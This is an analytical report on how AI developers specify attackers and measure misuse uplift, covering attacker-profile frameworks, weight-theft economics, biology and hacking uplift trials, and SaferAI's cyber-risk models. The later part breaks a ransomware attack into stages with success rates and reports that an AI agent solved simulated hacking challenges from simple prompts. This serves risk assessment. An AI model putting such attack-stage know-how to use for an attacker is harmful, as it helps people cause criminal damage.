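Zhang read the safety policies of twelve developers as they stood on 21 April 2026 and collected every description of an attacker who might misuse a model for hacking or for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Four developers (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) described no attacker in either area. Others used labels such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced", mostly without explaining them. A rare exception was the small company Magic, whose 2024 policy described a malicious person who has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate and spends three months and $1 million on computing. Zhang also noted that major developers of openly downloadable models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely published nothing of this kind, although they cannot take back a model once they have released it.

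Anthropic has since explained that its "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and help from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. On budget alone, that team falls between RAND's OC3, at $1 million, and OC4, at $10 million. Google uses "well-resourced" for states interested in its weights, and those states could spend far more. A reader who assumes that both companies mean the same attacker could misjudge the attacker's budget by a factor of a hundred or more.

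Zhang's alternative is to describe an attacker by six attributes and give each its own score:

- **Technical sophistication** runs from typing prompts into an existing product to inventing new AI methods.
- **Prior domain knowledge** is what the attacker already knows about, for example, biology or hacking.
- **Organisational capacity** runs from one person or a tiny group to an institution with at least a hundred members.
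- **Operational infrastructure** is the equipment and facilities the attacker can already use.
- **Financial capacity** has five bands, from under $1,000 to over $10 million.
- **Time horizon** has five bands, from under a day to more than six months.

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five each, so there are 12,500 possible profiles. Many would be rare or absurd, but the scheme can describe attackers that a single ranking handles badly. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher with useful training, a university laboratory and several months to spend, but almost no money. Another is a criminal group of five with more money and better AI skills, but little knowledge of its target and only a few days. A company might call both "moderately capable". Zhang would test how well a model helps someone with the researcher's expertise to plan, and how well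 it fills gaps in the criminals' knowledge.

These examples also show how easy it is to assign the wrong score. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer AI products, but assigns a score that the matrix reserves for people who run their own models. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but receive the score for attackers who own and control it. Readers can spot both mismatches because Zhang defines the tiers, but they could not find a similar mistake in a policy that describes an attacker only as "moderately skilled".

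Some of the tiers draw on records of real attackers. For the financial tiers, Zhang used a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The time tiers draw on 272 American terrorism cases and a company's records of how long hackers stayed inside networks before anyone noticed. The terrorism data measure preparation before an attack, while the hacking data measure time after a break-in, and Zhang treats them only as rough guides. They help set sensible boundaries, but they can't provide a probability that the next person to misuse an AI model will fall within them. The top financial tier is also very wide, covering both a $20 million operation and RAND's $1 billion OC5.

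### What naming the attacker in advance would fix

Zhang wants evaluators to fill in the profile before they run a test, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. This would remove some hidden choices. If a model solves a dangerous task on 5% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success is 23% in five independent attempts and over 99% in a hundred. A company that had not settled on an attacker's patience and budget could report either figure. A profile fixed in advance should determine the number of attempts and whether the test subjects are undergraduates or postdoctoral researchers.

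A shared set of attributes would also make companies' results easier to compare. Two companies that both announce "no significant uplift" may have tested different attackers, and the attributes would show this even if the companies still disagreed about which attacker matters.

Specifying an attacker in advance would not show that a company had chosen the right one. A developer could publish a precise profile of a weak attacker, test its model carefully against that profile, and learn nothing about stronger ones. Zhang's attributes cover only what an attacker has and knows, not the attacker's motive or how many people fit the profile. A profile therefore clarifies a conditional claim about a type of attacker but does not indicate how often that type attacks. Zhang leaves it to later work to decide how much risk is acceptable.

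### Who gains and who can steal

For models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, Google bases its recommended security level on who is likely to misuse them. Google argues that people with low to medium resources would probably gain the most from a model's help, and that they are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at OC3 level. It therefore recommends level 2+ instead of full SL3, even though it describes the theft or leak of such models' weights as potentially "highly damaging".

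Google does not say so, but the conclusion also depends on a more capable thief neither passing the weights on to the people who gain most from them nor doing severe damage personally. A skilled team may gain less than a novice in relative terms and still cause more additional harm, because it starts much closer to a working weapon.

The claim about theft is weaker for insiders than for outsiders. Someone with few resources can pose an OC3 threat if they work in the right place. Google partly deals with this in level 2+, which may include dedicated insider-risk teams and background checks. The claim could also weaken over time, because a model that helps amateurs with biology may also help them with hacking. The people who gain most from the model would then also become better at theft.

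Resale is a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose that each year amateurs have a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights themselves and criminal groups have a 5% chance, and that one criminal theft in five puts the weights on the public internet. Amateurs then have a 1% chance each year of getting the weights through criminals, a hundred times their chance of stealing them directly. In this invented case, both of Google's stated premises are true, but the amateurs' inability to steal the weights provides hardly any protection. Ransomware gangs already publish stolen files when victims refuse to pay.

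A thief can also keep the weights private and share only what the model produces. *Threat Models* (2024), a chart by the security company Irregular of how AI might help different attackers, lists automated attack tools made for others as a risk at every level from technical non-experts to states. The chart covers hacking, where software is easy to copy. Biological work is harder to package, but a capable group could still sell access to a model without safeguards and not share the weights.

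Google can reply that a state would probably keep a stolen model secret, and that a criminal group could lose money by giving away something it hoped to sell. Amateurs would also need suitable hardware, or someone willing to run the model for them. Zhang cites an estimate that openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, so a leak might only bring a danger forward by some months. Google allows for this by saying that it may recommend less security when similar models with weaker protection are already public. How much these replies help depends on how likely a thief is to share the weights, and Google gives no estimate of that.

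### The nuclear industry's specified attacker

Nuclear regulators have for decades used a *design basis threat*, a description of the attacker that a nuclear site must be able to withstand. For American power reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, may come in several teams and may have help from an insider. The threat also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The Commission keeps the details secret, including the number of attackers, and stages mock assaults on each plant at least once every three years.

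The Commission sets one standard for which attackers all nuclear power plants must plan for, while each AI company chooses its own. Under the nuclear rules, a plant's owner does not have to defend it against a foreign government or another enemy of the United States, because national defence is the government's job. Neither Anthropic's ASL-3 standard nor Google's level 2+ makes anyone else responsible for defending against the states it excludes.

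Even a regulator may not choose which attackers to plan for based on the threat alone. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had revised its design basis threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Commission staff had dropped or reduced some proposed elements after the industry objected. The GAO concluded that this made the revised threat appear to be based on what companies thought they could reasonably defend against, instead of on what terrorists might do. Google is open about making a similar trade-off when it cites concerns about innovation.

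### Setting the chance of attack to one

A formula from Sandia, the US laboratory behind the eight-level threat matrix, shows what a specified attacker adds to an estimate of risk. Mary Lynn Garcia, in her textbook *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2001), gives it as:

**risk = chance of attack × (1 − chance the defence works) × consequence**

The chance that the defence works is the chance that guards reach the attackers in time, multiplied by the chance that the guards then defeat them. If these are 90% and 80%, the defence works 72% of the time and fails 28% of the time. If a successful attack would cost $1 billion and the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, the risk is an expected loss of $280,000 a year.

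Because the chance of attack is so hard to estimate, engineers often set it to 1 and calculate the expected loss if an attack takes place, which Garcia calls conditional risk. In the example, this is $280 million. The method works well for comparing two designs against the same attacker, because the true chance of attack affects both equally, provided that the choice of design does not affect the attacker's decision to attack.

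Setting the chance of attack to 1 is much less suitable for comparing attackers. Suppose a company's defences fail against 5% of criminal attacks and 60% of state attacks, and each success does equal damage. If the chance of attack is set to 1 for both, states look twelve times as dangerous as criminals. If criminals actually have a 50% chance of attacking in a given year and states a 1% chance, criminals are about four times as dangerous as states. Using 1 is also not always the cautious choice, because it stands for a single attack, and a company that expects ten attacks a year faces a higher total risk.

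A company that sets a security line applies the same method to attackers below it, assuming that they will all attack and checking whether its defences would hold. It leaves attackers above the line out of the calculation, as if their chance of attack were zero. Anthropic said it left out states because it expected them to gain little from the weights, which is a reason about the consequences of an attack. Google's reason in the case of hacking was partly about consequences and partly about the cost of a better defence. Neither company claimed in these cases that the chance of attack was close to zero.

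Some companies consider how likely attacks are when they decide whether to release a model. Google includes past attempts at misuse among the factors it considers, and says safeguards should be stronger if the record suggests many attempts. OpenAI says it estimates both the probability and severity of harm, and counts an incident as severe if the model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Neither company's framework gives a probability for any class of attacker.

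A security plan that excludes only a few attackers can leave most of the risk in place. In the earlier invented example, 500 amateurs, five criminal groups and four states caused an expected 0.36 thefts a year. If a company stopped all the amateurs and criminal groups but did not plan for the states, it could truthfully say that it was protected against more than 99% of attackers. It would still expect 0.30 thefts a year, five-sixths of the original number.

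## Trials that measure what AI adds for novices and experts

A company that promises not to give novices much help with weapons needs to know how much its model helps them. The most direct way to find out is an *uplift trial*. Researchers recruit people with similar skills, randomly give some of them an AI model and the rest only the internet, set everyone the same task, and compare how many succeed. If the groups are large, a big gap between them is probably due to the AI rather than chance. A result stated only as "AI gives fourfold uplift" is incomplete. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that anyone reporting such a trial name the AI system, the outcome, the population, and what the comparison group had instead.

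An uplift trial estimates only one term in the formula for expected attacks, a tier's chance of success, with and without AI. Participants attempt a harmless substitute for an attack, so a 5% completion rate does not mean that 5% of real attackers would succeed. But the ratio of the completion rates with and without AI may still be a fair guide to how much AI would help real attackers with the same skills.

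### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest public trial of novices in a physical laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and offered them 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Seventy-six participants could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests.

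The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

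Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed all three core tasks. Active Site also published success rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
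| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of the AI group succeeded against 63% of the other group. Across the whole trial, the AI group finished growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people in the AI group completed the step. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further through them, but not to have helped more of them finish.

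### How much nine completions can show

The P-value for the main result was 0.759. If AI made no difference and nine people were going to succeed anyway, at least four of them would be in the AI group about 76% of the time. The result therefore isn't evidence of uplift, but it doesn't mean there is a 76% probability that AI is useless.

So few people succeeded that a handful of different outcomes could have changed the result. If two more people with AI had succeeded and two fewer without it, the success rate would have been 7.8% with AI and 3.9% without, almost double. The 95% confidence interval for the observed ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

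Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, by the usual formula for a one-sided test.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses the results for each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, so very large effects look unlikely. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for some caution, though other versions of the model gave similar overall estimates.

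The upper limit of 2.62 applies to a single task. A project with several steps could gain more, because improvements multiply. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be almost three times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of this, since the estimated gain for the core sequence, from the same model, was only 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. But a real project would have more steps than the trial, including obtaining the laboratory and materials, which Active Site supplied to participants.

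### What forecasters had expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the main result. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

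The trial clearly showed that the forecasters underestimated how hard the work is for novices, but it gave weaker evidence that they overestimated the help from AI. If 27% of novices with AI could do the tasks, a group of 77 would almost never produce only four successes. But the median forecasts also imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, and the confidence interval includes that ratio.

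An error about the starting level matters because risk models often rely on specialists to estimate a tier's chance of success. The median virologist overestimated the internet group's success rate more than fourfold, although that figure is uncertain because only 17 virologists took part. The forecasters also expected risk to rise less than proportionally with uplift. If a later trial found a fivefold gain for novices, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused epidemic would only about double.

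### Larger gains at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which tested novices on biology problems that can be solved entirely at a computer. The researchers, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used eight sets of difficult problems and allowed up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI got more than 17% right, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet.

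The study's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The ratio of success rates is about 3.5, which is a fairer comparison with Active Site's 1.42. The sample was small. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 people with scientific and programming experience typically did one longer task each. Some participants had already worked on testing language models, so they may have been better at using AI than most novices.

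On three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. On a virology test, for example, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. This shows how much AI can help a novice, but not how much it could help an expert, because the experts had no AI.

AI did not help on a long virology problem, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that problem, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage, which would have come from finding the right information. On many other problems, the models did better alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone and novices with AI scored 25%. Novices would have done better by handing in the model's answers, so the trial partly measured how well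 people use AI.

One explanation for the smaller effect in the laboratory is that the work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Another is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the trial's records to examine the DNA task, which begins with a planning step that needs only a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 went on to finish the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

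Rodriguez and colleagues used the participants' notebooks to work out that only 29 people had followed a workable plan in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. A lack of practical skill may therefore have held people back less than it seemed, and the models' mistakes may have mattered more. The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because people who settled on a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

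### A ten-person pilot and a trial of written plans

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 completed a routine procedure with bacteria on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates do not show what novices could do without that help.

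Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people vary too much, and trials are too small, for tests of statistical significance to make sense. They want researchers to start with an explicit description of the attacker, then record where people get stuck and how AI gets them past it. That is a good way to learn how uplift works, but it would not provide the success rates a risk calculation needs. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. But Active Site's experience shows that if hardly anyone succeeds with AI either, both groups' success rates end up near zero and the trial can't tell them apart.

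Trials that ask people to write plans can recruit many more participants. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts plan imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some used an Amazon model that had not yet been released, and specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used it. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the scoring range, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon then added safeguards and found that the model no longer met it.

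In the revision part of this trial, participants received the AI model and four more hours together, and no group received the extra hours without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra time. Requiring uplift on both kinds of task reduces this problem, because extra time could not explain a gain in plans written from scratch. The scores are also only specialists' estimates of whether a plan would work, because nobody could ethically test one.

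### Comparing skill levels

In 2024, OpenAI ran an early trial in which fifty biologists with PhDs and fifty students answered questions about how someone might create a biological threat. Half of each group had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students. Gupta and colleagues describe this as mild uplift at most, because the gains were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. They also list a RAND trial with 15 teams and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts from the same period, and neither found significant uplift.

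Those results come from the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 for the protocols they wrote with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes a June 2023 experiment in which people with different amounts of experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or a search engine. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, carried out at RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 novices and more technical participants attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points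 among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant.

Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first few questions of an attack. They think AI gave the novices basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. In the formula, more motivation would increase both the number of attempts and the chance of success.

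Data from a hacking competition suggest the opposite pattern. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. It reported large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores.

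Both patterns could be real, because the gain also depends on how hard the task is for the person attempting it. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by four:

| Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 95% | 99% | 4 points |

Novices may start near a 50% success rate on an easy task, where experts have little left to gain, but close to zero on a hard task, where experts may start near 50%. A trial with one level of difficulty could therefore show a larger gain for either group, depending on that level, even if AI changes everyone's odds by the same factor.

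### Are the participants like attackers?

Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Twenty-five of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. A determined attacker could study in the evenings, ask strangers for help and continue for longer than eight weeks, none of which the trial allowed. More effort would probably raise success rates both with and without AI, but it is hard to know whether the ratio between them would rise or fall, because a persistent person might get more out of AI or might manage without it. In the laboratory trial, participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

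Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in an essay for the research group METR that such trials may underestimate what AI makes possible outside them. Many participants were slow to learn how to use the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Other developers may also need months to build useful tools around a new model.

The people who attempt attacks may be very unusual for their tier. If AI made a decisive difference to only one novice in 200, a group of 77 would probably not include such a person. Researchers can't solve this problem by recruiting would-be attackers, and a larger sample of students would help only if the unusual people were willing to sign up.

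The word "novice" also covers different people in different trials.

| Trial | Who counted as a novice |
|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | People with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience; 81% were undergraduates, and half of all participants came from biology-related fields |
| Zhang and colleagues | People with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, including some with degrees in other sciences |
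| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Employees of a national laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory |
| Gupta and colleagues | For most weapon types, people with at least one relevant college-level course but no completed degree in the subject |

The trials differ in whom they call a novice, and company policies vary just as much. A philosophy graduate could be a novice for Zhang and colleagues but would know too little for most of the planning trial. Gupta and colleagues excluded such people because they thought someone without basic technical knowledge could not act on a model's advice. Under the Los Alamos definition, even an experienced physicist could count as a novice.

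Novices can also gain enough experience to leave that category. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak estimate that a beginner can learn manual laboratory techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and how to follow a whole procedure in weeks to months. They think that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years, but that the simplest routes to misuse do not require that skill. Active Site's results support only part of this. After eight weeks, more than half of the internet group could grow cells, but fewer than one in five could assemble the DNA or produce the virus. However, anyone who had attended regularly had by then gained far more than two weeks of experience, so they would no longer have qualified for the trial.

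### Results that age within months

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running, according to METR. Righetti suggests running similar trials about twice a year and using the results to check cheaper tests that companies can repeat for every model.

The hacking trial's results were out of date before RAND published them in May 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs, with Anthropic's models as of April. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process stalled. People using 2025 chatbots had eight hours and almost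 never solved the harder challenges.

A novice who hands the whole job to an agent may be about as likely to succeed as the agent itself, and a trial of people using chatbots will understate what that novice could do. The result does not show that novices can now break into any company, because the simulated systems had known weaknesses and no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include such defenders.

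In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). At that rate, that length would have grown about tenfold between August 2025 and December 2026.

Results from a physical laboratory may stay valid for longer, because someone still has to do the practical work. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The later reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is a reason to expect higher rates, because they report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with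 poorly worded questions.

A rough calculation shows that better advice alone could turn the null result into a large effect. Sixty people in the AI group got far enough in the DNA task to request materials. If all of them had used a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That would have raised the group's success rate from 16% to 32%, compared with 18% for the internet group. The estimate is generous, since the 41% comes from people who may have been more capable.

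### Whether novices or experts matter more

Some people working on biosecurity think trials should concentrate on experts. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they may be able to use a dangerous capability years before a trial detects large uplift for novices. Past attackers have also included people with graduate training, such as some members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s.

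People between novice and expert may also matter. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist who needs help with one part of a biological project may have much less to learn than a student who needs help with all of it.

Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving experts out. The first is that experts can already plan attacks, so including them would inflate the measured uplift. That would happen if a trial compared experts who had AI with novices who did not, but not if it randomly assigned experts to work with or without AI, because the experts without AI would show what experts can already do. The second reason is stronger. Most company policies focus on whether a model creates new attackers, and experts could already be dangerous without it. But a policy that covers only new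 attackers will miss a model that makes existing attackers more successful.

The main argument for studying novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose that novices make 1,000 attempts at an attack for every attempt by an expert. Without AI, a novice succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and an expert once in 100, so each group has 0.01 expected successes per expert attempt. If AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by five and doubles an expert's, novices add 0.04 expected successes and experts add 0.01, so most of the additional successful attacks come from novices.

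The answer changes if an expert's success causes ten times as much damage as a novice's, because the experts in this example then add two and a half times as much harm as the novices do. People who agree on every trial result can still disagree about which group matters more if they assume different attempt rates or levels of damage.

The argument about early warning does not depend on these numbers. Even if novices are the main danger, a trial of experts could reveal a model's abilities sooner than a trial of novices, provided that experts benefit first. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, as the hacking studies show. Agents that need little guidance could also shorten the delay before novices benefit.

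Expert trials are also harder to run. Experts are scarce and differ greatly from one another, so two small groups may be unequal before the trial starts. One solution is for each expert to do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in a random order, so that researchers can compare each person with themselves. According to METR's essay, trials are also difficult when teams of experts are trying to design something new, because there may be no agreed standard of success. Active Site avoided this problem because it could check its participants' work against an established procedure.

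## SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates four factors for each of nine kinds of cyberattack: how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Multiplying the factors gives an expected loss in dollars per year, with and without AI. An uplift trial can estimate how much AI raises the chance of success, but not the other three factors.

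### Nine attacks across five tiers

Murray and colleagues took their attackers from RAND's five categories, applied to actors instead of operations, and paired them with targets and methods.

| Tier | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing, then altering invoices | Small and medium-sized businesses |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Organisations with sensitive data, such as clinics |
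| OC2 | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Small and medium-sized businesses |
| OC3 | Flooding a network with traffic | Banks, shops and telecoms companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small business |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large business |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Regional electricity company |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Major electricity company |
| OC5 | Espionage | Large aerospace and weapons contractor |

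None of the nine scenarios involves stealing model weights. Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so finding uplift in most of them does not show that AI helps with most attacks.

### Ten ransomware gangs

SaferAI shows its full working for the small-business ransomware scenario. An OC3 gang of about ten people breaks into a business with 75 to 250 employees through a known flaw in internet-facing software, steals data, encrypts the victim's files and demands a ransom. The baseline assumes that AI gives the gang no significant help and draws mostly on records from the previous two or three years.

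Nobody has counted these gangs, so Murray and colleagues estimated their number from a larger group. Many ransomware gangs are *affiliates*, which use software supplied by a bigger criminal operation and share the proceeds. They start with 700 affiliates and assume that about 200 are ten-person gangs. Of those, 40% attack businesses of this size. Of the gangs that do, 40% both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those break in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs.

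The 700 is itself a guess based on LockBit, a ransomware operation that had 193 affiliates at its height. It covers only eight operations, although Murray and colleagues thought there were about 80. The ten gangs are also a small part of their tier, since the same calculation includes 190 other OC3 gangs that do something else.

Attempts were even harder to estimate, because hardly anyone records failed attacks. Three rough methods gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts per gang per year, and Murray and colleagues settled on 200. They got 350 by assuming that each member of a gang of ten has three or four successes a year and that one attempt in ten succeeds. Part of the evidence for the number of successes was that LockBit's affiliates averaged about three victims a year, but an affiliate can be one person or a whole gang. If the gang of ten has only three or four successes a year in total, the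 same method gives 35 attempts, less than half the bottom of the published range.

For the chance of success, they divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what hackers do. Two preparatory steps always succeed in the model. The other nine, each conditional on the one before, are:

- breaking in (60%)
- running malicious code (50%)
- gaining administrator rights (70%)
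- exploring the network (85%)
- spreading to other machines (65%)
- collecting data (90%)
- keeping contact with the infected machines (90%)
- getting the data out (85%)
- encrypting the files (80%)

Multiplying these gives 6.4%. In the model, the whole attack fails if any step fails, but a real gang that steals data and fails to encrypt anything can still demand money.

Recovering from a successful attack costs the victim an estimated $650,000. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, averaging $550,000, which adds $165,000 to the average cost. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would succeed about 128 times a year and cause about $104 million in damage. Murray and colleagues round down the damage per attack and get $102 million.

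The table shows how that total changes when one input moves to its published 5th or 95th percentile and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Best estimate | Range | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | $10 million to $417 million |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 75 to 500 | $39 million to $261 million |
| Running malicious code, the least certain step | 50% | 20% to 90% | $42 million to $188 million |
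| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | $60 million to $213 million |
| Average ransom cost | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | $90 million to $134 million |

Each baseline had one reviewer, a cybersecurity expert. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues gave one of them twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified. He objected to all three, according to their methodology paper.

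They also compared the model with the ransoms gangs actually collect. If every affiliate earned as much per person as the ten gangs, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year, not far from an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. This supports the model's total, but twice as many gangs making half as many attempts each would have passed the same check.

### From test scores to attacks

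To add AI to the model, SaferAI measured AI capability using two *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Experts looked at a task, assumed that it was the hardest one an AI could reliably solve, and estimated what a gang with unrestricted use of that AI could do. Repeating this for harder tasks gives a rough curve relating test score to each factor in the formula.

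Some of these links are weak. Murray and colleagues tied the number of gangs to BountyBench because its tasks resemble the early steps of an attack. They tied the size of the ransom to Cybench, partly because some of its puzzles involve cryptography. They concede that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark.

AI systems also don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. In the best BountyBench result available, a version of OpenAI's Codex solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. To turn this into a single level, Murray and colleagues added the ranks to get 113, then found how many of the easiest tasks have ranks that add up to about the same total. The ranks of the first 14 add up to 105. They therefore modelled Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

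The experts gave their estimates through a version of the *Delphi method*, which RAND developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the classic form: specialists answer separately and explain their reasoning, a facilitator sends round an anonymous summary, and everyone revises their answers over several rounds. This is meant to let them share arguments without the most senior or confident person settling the matter. SaferAI's version had two rounds of private estimates with an online group discussion in between, so the experts heard one another's arguments directly.

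SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each of ten factors and five levels of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round, so they covered only the small-business ransomware scenario.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to play five different security specialists and estimate how much AI helps attackers. Most of the study's results are therefore a language model's estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values.

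### What AI does to the ransomware estimate

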